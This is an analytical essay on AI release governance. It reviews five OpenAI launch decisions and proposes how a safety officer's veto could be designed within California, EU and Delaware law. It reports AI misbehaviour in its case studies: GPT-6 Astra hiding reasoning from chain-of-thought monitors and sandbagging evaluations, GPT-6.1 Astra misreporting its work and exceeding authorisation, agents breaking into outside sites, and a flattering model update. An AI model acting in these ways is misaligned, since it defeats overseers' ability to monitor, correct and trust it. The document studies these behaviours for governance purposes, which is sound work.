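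The head of product at company A can't rely on the general claim that somebody worse will go ahead. She has to show that B's safeguards are weaker, that A's customers would stay with B after a three-week delay, and that launching a model with a known fault would leave people safer than losing those customers to B.

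## Release decisions in which safety findings were at stake

Company A is hypothetical, but OpenAI has had several disputes like A's since 2022. In the five cases below, people either found a safety problem or had very little time to look for one, and the company had commercial reasons to go ahead. All five come from OpenAI because outsiders know more about its decisions than about other companies'. Former employees and directors have talked to reporters, and OpenAI has published accounts of some of its mistakes. Other companies may have made worse decisions that have not become public.

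### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products. By 2022 the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve major new models before public release. This was a form of joint approval, so on paper it was the strongest check in any of the five cases.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing it. Before testing ended, Microsoft tried an early version on some Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the trial to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in the trial, but later confirmed that it had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed it beforehand.

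In November 2022, during a trial of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, a user complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, was rude. Kokotajlo said the safety board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the trial. When Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some users and told a reporter that it loved him. Within two weeks, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns.

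Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's directors learned of the breach in India by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting and asked about it. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

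The safety board's power to refuse consent was of little use because Microsoft could start a trial without asking the board. Someone at Microsoft may have chosen to skip the review, or may have thought that a small trial didn't count as a release. Outsiders can't tell which, and they don't know whether the board would have refused.

Competition doesn't explain the Indian trial very well, since the trial began before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 set off a race among companies to release chatbots. It explains the February launch better, because Microsoft was openly trying to take search users from Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

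### The launch of GPT-4o

On 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a faster model that could also handle speech and images. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before the conference, and that the safety staff had nine days for their assessment and worked up to 20 hours a day.

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that the company sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. A member of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, said the time had been tight but sufficient. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful.

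OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on the launch, and the board could have reversed it. There is no public sign that anyone recommended against releasing the model. Staff complained that the launch date was set first and the tests had to fit the schedule.

According to the *Journal*, a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, which staff had not detected before the launch. But the safety report OpenAI published in August rated the model's persuasion as borderline "medium", and the rules at the time allowed medium-risk models to be released, so a correct result in May might not have stopped the launch.

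It's harder to say what else the staff missed. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that testers who once had months to examine a new OpenAI model now sometimes had just days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Exhausted people working for nine days could easily miss something like that.

A veto would have helped here only if its holder had been willing to block the release because the tests were rushed, without any finding of danger. That refusal is hard to defend to a chief executive who wants to launch before Google. It's easier to defend under a rule that a release must wait for the holder's consent, because the holder can say that the work isn't finished.

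In June 2024, OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's new voice mode by a month, partly to improve how well the model detected and refused certain content. OpenAI had already announced the model ahead of Google.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a post on 2 May explaining what had gone wrong.

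One of the changes OpenAI had made to the model's training was to add a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before a launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, so its only grounds for withholding the update were the testers' impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

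The company's account doesn't name the people who made the decision. The testers could evidently only advise, because OpenAI released the update despite their doubts. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users had been more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. This suggests that competition may have mattered even though no competitor was about to launch a flattering chatbot. OpenAI was competing for people's attention, and a model that held it scored better on the figures the company used to compare versions.

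The update also fell outside OpenAI's main safety framework. Earlier in April 2025, the company had said it would stop assessing models for persuasion and manipulation before release, and would instead address those risks through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used the models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The older tests covered propaganda rather than flattery, so they might not have caught the problem, but nobody outside the product's launch process had a clear duty to look for it.

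OpenAI could undo the release quickly because it ran the model on its own computers. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. But ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the model, and outsiders can't tell how many acted on bad advice.

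OpenAI promised several changes in May 2025. It would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even without precise measurements and even if users liked the model
- explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch
- add an optional test phase for users who wanted to give feedback early
- give more weight to testers who interact with the model
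- build evaluations for sycophancy
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations

The first of these changes comes closest to a veto. In principle, a vague doubt could now stop a launch, but OpenAI didn't specify who could decide that a doubt was serious enough. The testers have a better argument than before, but they have no more power if the people who launched the update still weigh the testers' impressions against the user figures.

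### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had several weeks' warning that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerous. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded from internal tests and experts' judgement that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

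The evidence became stronger over the next few weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used it to gain control. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests run by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file.

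On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. The tougher requirements for such a model had been theoretical until then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group.

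#### A weaker safeguard

OpenAI launched Astra even though one of its safeguards had become less reliable. The company monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to do badly on an evaluation on purpose without being caught, it could do so. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to commit certain kinds of sabotage.

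OpenAI thought other results outweighed this. Astra could evade the monitors mostly when testers told it to, and it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. These arguments are reasonable, but a low count is less reassuring if the model can hide its reasoning, because the monitors may have missed some misbehaviour. Six days after the launch, OpenAI clarified in the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

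Company A's staff are in a similar situation, with a measured weakness in one safeguard, other safeguards that look better, and a launch date. At OpenAI, someone decided that the safeguards were good enough as a whole. A cautious veto holder could have decided otherwise on the same evidence.

#### Who approved the launch

Neither OpenAI's announcement of 1 September nor its safety overview of 3 September names the person or body that gave final approval. Under the framework in force, the chief executive or a delegate had the authority to decide, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

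The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should also have been involved. In 2024, OpenAI promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until they had dealt with any concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the committee as "supposedly" having an effective right of approval, including over model releases. Neither of OpenAI's two announcements records any SSC approval of Astra, so an outsider can't tell whether the directors examined the evidence closely or only heard a summary.

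From August, OpenAI required a new Astra model to pass alignment evaluations before employees could use it, and then restricted its use inside the company for a period. A test like this can block a model without anyone having to veto it, and a product leader can't argue with a score as she might with a colleague. But someone still sets the pass mark and can change it, and OpenAI hasn't explained who. These tests also applied to internal use, whereas OpenAI based its decision to release Astra to customers on a broader judgement.

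Competition was strong. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week. OpenAI didn't give competition as a reason for the timing, and it had accepted a delay while competitors continued. The public record is consistent with OpenAI having waited exactly as long as the safeguards needed, but also with it having stopped improving them once a longer delay would have been too harmful to its business.

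Later in September, OpenAI built "dots", which it describes as always-on agents, on top of Astra. A company can therefore decide to use a model in riskier ways after releasing it, and a veto over only the original launch would not cover those decisions.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

On 17 August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, while the company was assessing Astra. The team had been responsible for such assessments. It was disbanded a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was cutting side projects before its planned stock market listing and described the change as streamlining. Senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

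The next day, OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its preparedness team. It said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Engadget, which had published the original claim, corrected it in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). Engadget understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

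Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't dispute that different senior people now handled different risks. The two accounts differ largely on whether people who work on separate risks under one head of safety still count as a team. The *Financial Times* is a reputable newspaper and hadn't withdrawn its report as of 18 August, but OpenAI flatly denies the closure. It therefore shouldn't be treated as an established fact.

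The change matters for release decisions mainly because it affects who puts the evidence together. A team with its own head can compare results across subjects and take an overall view to the SAG. If each specialist reports separately, Jain may be the only person below the top executives who sees everything, which would make her judgement much more important. If she supports a launch, a cyber specialist who disagrees has no separate head of preparedness to turn to.

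OpenAI also lost experienced people. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relays the newspaper's report that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloé Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam had recently left. New leaders may be just as careful, but they have had less time to build the reputation that gets a chief executive to listen to them.

The testing also appears to have continued to work. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 6 August, about a week after the reported closure, and paused work because of it. In September its tests of the next Astra model revealed serious problems with deception and overstepping instructions, which didn't belong to any of the three specialist areas. The reorganisation evidently didn't stop OpenAI from finding dangers. It may have made the findings easier to overrule, but no public case shows that.

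### GPT-6.1 Astra

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It ‘Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar’* (2026).

InfoCom reports that the new model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, and was less prone to giving up when a task got hard, which OpenAI calls laziness. But it was worse in two ways that matter for safety. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went beyond what they had authorised by carrying on without asking permission and, in some cases, trying to use outside tools even when this might have been unsafe.

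Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist when it meets an obstacle. A model that never gives up on a task will find more ways to finish it, including some that the user wouldn't have allowed. Both Jain and NDTV Profit, which relays the *Journal's* report, describe the gains as not enough to make up for the problems.

This was similar to the choice OpenAI had faced in April 2025. Each time, a new version was better by some measures, but its behaviour worried people inside the company. OpenAI launched in 2025 but not in 2026, perhaps because it kept its promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. The evidence was also better in 2026, because testers had measured declines rather than a feeling that something was off. Safety staff can persuade a chief executive with good measurements in cases where an impression wouldn't be enough.

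#### Safety staff, management or the board

The published accounts don't establish who made the decision. They attribute it to OpenAI or to "the company".

The safety staff clearly had a large part in the decision to abandon the launch. The *Journal* reported that the decision came after researchers flagged the behaviour, and the head of safety systems, rather than a product leader, explained it to reporters. Management is therefore unlikely to have acted against the staff's advice, but this doesn't show that the staff could have stopped the launch if management had wanted to go ahead.

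Under OpenAI's published rules, management had the final say, so the simplest explanation is that the chief executive or a delegate accepted the safety staff's findings. Altman could also have made Jain, a member of the safety staff, his delegate. She would then have made the decision, but with authority that he had given her and could have withdrawn.

The board could also have stopped the launch through the SSC, but none of the accounts mentions the committee. The SSC belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano to the committee in September 2026. He had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so he was well able to question management's evidence, but his appointment doesn't show that the committee did so in this case.

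Management seems to have made the decision after the safety staff persuaded it. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything that would settle this.

#### Pressure in both directions

Cancelling the launch had a commercial cost. The news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often shown new models and competed with Anthropic for programmers. But OpenAI had other models to offer.

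There was also strong pressure not to launch. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI had by then admitted that its agents had broken into an Australian health statistics site, accessed American government websites and leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) notes that Altman had joined calls to slow AI development earlier that month. If OpenAI had released a model known to exceed its instructions and that model had then broken into a system, the release would have been very hard to explain.

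The case is a weak test of the safety staff's influence because their findings, the company's reputation and its legal position all favored the same decision. Company A's safety staff would find it harder to influence a release, because A has had no public scandal and its head of product can argue that B is about to launch.

The press accounts give no scores, so an outsider can't tell whether the model was slightly or far worse than its predecessor. OpenAI also didn't clarify whether it would keep testing the model internally. Cancelling a release doesn't prevent accidents during internal testing, and ITPro points out that the recent incidents came largely from the company's own evaluations, not from customers.

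### Vetoes, persuasion and neither

None of the five cases shows safety staff using a veto to stop a launch that management wanted.

| Decision | What safety staff or reviewers could do | Who apparently decided | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial in India, 2022 | The joint board could refuse approval | Microsoft | A veto that Microsoft bypassed |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Advise | OpenAI's leadership | Neither; the launch date limited the tests |
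| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Advise | OpenAI; the people aren't public | Persuasion that failed |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Advise; some tests could block internal use | Apparently the leadership | Persuasion, helped by written rules |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Advise | Probably the leadership | Persuasion that succeeded |

The later cases went better than the earlier ones, but they don't show that advice is enough or how OpenAI would treat a warning in a quiet year. The company made both decisions within three months of a major scandal, and it was under unusual scrutiny in August and September 2026. Its written rules also already required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, and safety staff who want a delay are in a much better position when the company has publicly promised one.

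These cases also don't show that a veto would have made things worse. In April 2025, a tester with a veto might well have let the update through, since the only complaint was that it felt slightly off. In May 2024, a veto holder could have asked for more time, but the company would then have launched after Google. In India, a stronger veto wouldn't have helped unless someone at Microsoft had been required to report the trial first.

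Successful vetoes may go unreported. If the head of safety refuses a release in March and the engineers fix the problem by April, the public sees only an April launch. The company has little reason to reveal that the model was dangerous in March, and disclosing the delay could help competitors. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

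The public sometimes learns of a withheld model only because it has caused trouble. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has never named, played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Outsiders would probably never have heard of the model if it had stayed inside its test environment.

A chief executive may also overrule a sound warning and release a dangerous model that no attacker happens to exploit, and then neither side has much reason to talk about it. The public record is therefore missing both vetoes that worked and warnings that management wrongly ignored without visible harm. Five cases from one company, most of which became public through leaks or scandals, can't show which is more common.

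## How a veto can be designed and limited

The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI could refuse a public release of GPT-4, but Microsoft began its trial in India without asking the board. Anyone drafting a veto has to look in advance for ways a release could bypass it. The extra rules needed to close these gaps also delay releases that would have been safe.

### Releases and internal use

A veto should cover any access by people outside the company, even a small group. Otherwise a product team can avoid the veto by calling a launch a trial. It should also cover large updates and new powers for a model that is already on the market. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users was an update, and OpenAI built its always-on agents on a model it had released weeks earlier.

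Internal use is harder to deal with. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a veto over releases alone would have come too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a company might use a model for AI research without noticing that the model is pursuing its own goals, and the model could then plant flaws in its successors. But researchers constantly try out new versions, and a full review of each would halt their work.

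Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, propose two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team of employees tests a model before other staff use it, sets technical restrictions and writes a report. An independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board then decides whether the company may use the model, who may use it and for what. The board therefore holds the veto, while the testers only advise. Its members could be outside experts whom the company appoints or, if national security is at stake, government officials. Stix and colleagues concede that an outside board can fail if somebody can overrule or disband it.

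Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines the American government building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every mental task) in a single project. The project's board would have to approve each model at several checkpoints, including before staff use it and whenever it gets access to new systems or data. A company could copy these two checkpoints fairly easily by requiring safety staff's consent before a new model gets internet access or before the whole company starts using it, while exempting small experiments.

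### What triggers a refusal

A company could let its safety staff stop a release only when a model fails a test set in advance. That rule is predictable, but it would have helped little in two of OpenAI's cases. The staff who had nine days to test GPT-4o didn't detect a failure in time, and the testers who felt uneasy about the flattering update had no test for flattery.

Company A could instead require the veto holder to approve every covered release. She could then refuse because the model failed a test, because the tests weren't finished, or because the model did something dangerous that nobody could explain. The last reason could become an excuse for blocking anything she dislikes, so she should have to write down what result would change her mind.

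### Who has to prove what

Suppose A repairs its safeguard, and testers then try 50 times to get attack code and fail every time. A's standard is still a success rate of at most 1%. If the safety staff must prove that the model is unsafe, they have no evidence and A releases it. If the product team must prove that it is safe, A has to keep testing, because a safeguard that lets through 5% of attacks would block all 50 attempts about 8% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the testers need about 300 attempts without a single success. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. A may be able to afford that many automated attacks, but not that many attacks by human experts.

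Hastings-Woodhouse puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to present a safety case to the board. She accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models far more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A single government project could perhaps tolerate pauses, but a company under the same rule might never release another flagship model. It would do better to make the product team prove that a model meets a stated standard, and the veto holder justify any doubts that go beyond that standard.

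### One holder or several

Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse would give technical staff a similar power over training runs. Anyone who suspected extreme and imminent danger could order a halt through a single senior colleague on a rota. While on duty, that colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

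Short initial stops make this workable. If 200 people at A could each stop a release, and each had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, about 87% of launches would face at least one false alarm. Delaying that many launches by a day each would be a nuisance, but delaying them by three weeks each would do serious damage.

Hastings-Woodhouse also considers that saboteurs might pretend to have a safety concern. Her alternative is to let staff request a pause, which a review team would have to consider quickly. The review could be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes of training, but it would usually be quick enough for a release that A has planned for weeks.

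For longer stops, A could rely on one officer or a panel. If any panel member can refuse a release, the panel will block many safe models. If two approvals out of three are enough, reviewers as accurate and independent as those in the two-signature calculation would together approve 97% of safe models and 22% of unsafe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for each reviewer alone. This advantage shrinks if all three defer to the same chair. A single officer is easier to hold responsible than a panel, but also easier to replace with someone compliant.

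### How long a stop lasts and who can lift it

A veto holder who can stop a release indefinitely has little reason to finish her tests. But if the veto expires automatically, management could deny the testers computing power and wait for it to lapse. A company could set a fixed period for the veto, let the holder renew it only for a named test or repair, and pause the countdown while she lacks the resources she needs.

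Someone has to be able to override a veto, because the person who issued it may be wrong and the case for releasing may depend on matters outside their expertise. The board should hold that power, not the chief executive. The company may lose its lead if the directors take a month to meet, but if they decide in an hour, they will probably accept whatever summary they get. A week seems a reasonable limit, and the veto should stand if they haven't decided by then.

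The directors should give written reasons, which a court or their successors can examine later. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority for decisions that are easy to reverse and a larger one for those that aren't. A's directors might then need a simple majority to override a refusal if A would host the model itself, and two-thirds if A would publish the weights.

### Appointment, pay and removal

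Many large companies divide responsibility for risk between three groups. Business teams manage the risks of what they sell, and risk specialists support and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether these arrangements work, and report to the board instead of to management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) found no sign that any leading AI developer had such auditors.

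An auditor at A wouldn't stop releases, but could tell the directors how far to trust the people who request a release and the people who refuse it. For example, the auditor could check whether the product team gave the testers a convenient version of the model, or whether the head of safety keeps refusing releases on weak evidence. Employees could also take concerns to the auditor without going through their managers.

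Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks to audits. Senior management often finds informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, and few people know both auditing and AI. Audits also take time. He thinks an audit of GPT-4's risk assessments could have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing the model.

Management could influence a veto holder in the same informal ways. Independent directors should therefore appoint her for a fixed term and approve her budget, and they shouldn't be able to dismiss her simply for refusing a release. Her pay shouldn't depend on launches or revenue. This is difficult at AI companies, where employees often hold shares that gain value after a successful launch, so A might have to pay her entirely in cash.

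### What the company records and publishes

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that have to meet European and Californian rules. A company that follows it reports how it decided to go ahead with a model and justifies the remaining risk. A company with a safety veto should keep an equally full record of refusals and their consequences. After a few years, the directors would have some evidence of whether their veto holder was too strict.

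A could publish each refusal and its outcome after about three months, without the technical details. Publishing a refusal immediately would show attackers where to look and let B know that A's release was blocked. If A never published refusals, outsiders couldn't tell whether the veto was real.

### Claims about competitors

A could deal with the head of product's claims about B in three ways.

#### The board judges competitors

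In this design, the safety staff judge only the risk from A's model, and the board decides whether B's conduct justifies releasing it anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse's project has a similar split, with a board that judges technical safety and a separate division that tracks foreign competitors. She admits that the boundary isn't sharp, since fear of falling behind can unintentionally influence how much risk people accept.

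With this division, nobody can present a guess about B as a finding about A's safeguard. The directors can also weigh effects on customers and national security, which safety staff have no particular skill in judging. But directors work part-time and rely on executives for information. Because the executives want to launch, they may pass on rumours that B is close to release but leave out rumours that B has found a fault.

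#### Safety staff judge everything

Company A could let its safety staff judge the risks from both its own models and those of its competitor, company B. The staff are well placed to test B's released models and estimate how much harm those already make possible. A single group can also decide quickly and weigh all the risks together.

However, the head of product would then direct all her arguments about B at the head of safety, who is supposed to resist commercial pressure. The head of safety might approve an unsafe model because of a rumour, or refuse a safe one because she hopes B will follow. Either way, people would treat her guess about B as a technical judgement.

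#### Unverified claims don't count

In the strictest design, A ignores any claim about a competitor that it can't verify. It could consider B's released models, because A's staff can test them, and perhaps a finding from an outside evaluator with access to B. Similarly, METR's template requires strong protection against theft of a model's weights unless a better model is already free to download, which anyone can check.

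This rule keeps rumours out of the decision, including those that favour waiting. But nobody can verify a prediction of how B would react to a delay, so A would always hold a model that failed its standard until B had launched something. Holding the model would be a serious mistake if B's model were dangerous enough and A's delay hurried B's launch.

#### What each design does in the case of A and B

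The table uses the earlier failure rates of 5% for A's safeguard and, if B launches, 20% for B's.

| Design | Before B launches | After B launches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board judges competitors | Staff refuse; the board can override them if the forecast about B persuades it | Staff test B's model and report to the board, which can override | Directors hear about B mainly from management |
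| Safety staff judge everything | The head of safety decides alone and could go either way | She can accept the 5% rate the same day | Her guess about B passes for a safety finding |
| Unverified claims don't count | A holds until the repair works | A can take B's model into account | A ignores forecasts that may be right |

The first design fits A best because the safety staff judge only what they can measure, and it still allows for the rare case in which B's reaction matters more than A's own failures. Anthropic similarly requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to approve some arguments about marginal risk. A could also require its directors to write down their evidence about B, as in the strictest design.

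### A model clause

A could write the first design into its policy as follows:

1. The company may not give anyone outside it access to a new or substantially changed model without the Safety Officer's written consent. Trials of any size count as access.
2. The officer may refuse if the model fails the company's published safety standard, if required tests are unfinished, or if the model behaves dangerously in a way nobody can explain. She must disregard what competitors have done or may do.
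3. A refusal lasts up to 21 days. The officer may renew it by naming the test or repair that is still outstanding. The clock stops while the company withholds staff, information or computing power she needs.
4. Only the board may lift a refusal early. Two-thirds of the directors who don't work for the company must agree, after hearing from the officer in private. They must decide within seven days of a request, and the refusal stands until they do.
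5. If the directors rely on a competitor's conduct, they must record their evidence for it, why a delay would make it worse, and what would show that they were wrong.
6. The same directors appoint the officer for four years and set her pay, which may not depend on launches or revenue. They may dismiss her only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job.
7. The company publishes each refusal, its outcome and the reasons within 90 days, without details that would help attackers.
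8. A change to this clause or to the safety standard needs the same two-thirds vote and takes effect after 60 days.

If A planned to launch on Friday, the officer could refuse the release on Thursday and specify what needed to be fixed. The head of product could appeal to the board that evening, but she would need stronger evidence than industry talk to satisfy the fifth point. If A had six outside directors, four would have to side with her. Meanwhile, the officer could allow a limited release to vetted defenders.

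The clause has several weak points. Because the officer must ignore competitors, she has to refuse a model that fails the standard even if a worse one is already on sale. In a careless industry, the board could face so many of these cases that it routinely overrode her. Product staff could also argue that an update wasn't a substantial change, and the officer could repeatedly delay a release by asking for another repair.

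The protection against dismissal depends on the directors, and whoever controls the company's votes can usually replace them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so a rule like this would bind him only as long as he wanted it to. The clause also doesn't cover internal use, so A would need a separate rule for that, like the one Stix and colleagues propose. B can also read the clause, so if it learns of a refusal, it knows that A will probably be out of the market for up to three weeks.

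### What the law requires

#### California

In *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency" and left safety partly to the care developers take. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*, the framework must cover how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance that puts these processes into practice. The company can choose its own governance, so SB 53 doesn't require a veto.

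However, SB 53 can give some legal force to a veto that a company adopts voluntarily, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for such a company, but a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would be embarrassing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise A to keep the veto out of its framework.

A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, though the law doesn't define "material", as DLA Piper (2025) points out. A company could therefore abolish its veto, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. OpenAI promises to present material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "for oversight", but doesn't promise to obtain the committee's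 approval.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the act as foundational but limited and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk.

#### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. One way they can show compliance is to follow the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign the chapter commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

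The Code covers internal governance in more detail than SB 53. Companies have to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking risks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. They are also supposed to give those people enough independence. But the Code gives internal auditors a role only if the company has them, and it leaves each company to decide who makes the final judgement, so a chief executive who decides alone could comply.

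Officials hold the strongest legal power to stop a release in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This is a right to reverse a release, because a company doesn't need the Commission's consent before it launches.

#### The White House accord

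On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. A company could give the new committee a veto over releases, but none of the reported terms requires one.

#### Directors' duties

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, so they can accept a costly delay for the public's sake. OpenAI's directors have less discretion on safety and security. Under terms the company agreed with California and Delaware in 2025, they may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when making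 those decisions. An OpenAI director who voted to override a veto purely to protect revenue would break that rule.

Delaware law also limits how much of its authority a board can give away. Directors may delegate decisions to an officer, but they remain responsible for managing the company unless its charter provides otherwise. A veto that the board could never lift would be open to challenge. One that the board can override by a two-thirds vote is safer, though A's lawyers would probably want the voting rule in the charter or bylaws.

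Directors can face lawsuits for ignoring safety. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021, a lower Delaware court let a similar case proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX. Such claims rarely succeed, and courts seldom second-guess directors' informed, good-faith decisions. A veto that directors could override in writing would help them show that they had paid attention to safety, but it would also create a record of every warning they rejected.

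#### Protection for staff who report concerns

SB 53 extends whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The law forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the authorities or a manager about what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel.

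This protects people who disclose a danger, but not necessarily those who refuse to approve a release. A head of safety who explains her refusal in a memo to the chief executive may be able to argue that the memo was a protected report. Her case would be weaker if she refused only because the tests were unfinished. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks AI dangers may be too uncertain for employees to prove that one is substantial and specific. She favours protecting anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

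She also suggests protecting staff inside an organisation with a panel like the one at America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where three people review an employee's technical objection, ideally including experts from outside the employee's chain of command. In her version, a representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. A could use such a panel when testers object to a release that the head of safety has approved.

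#### Agreements between companies

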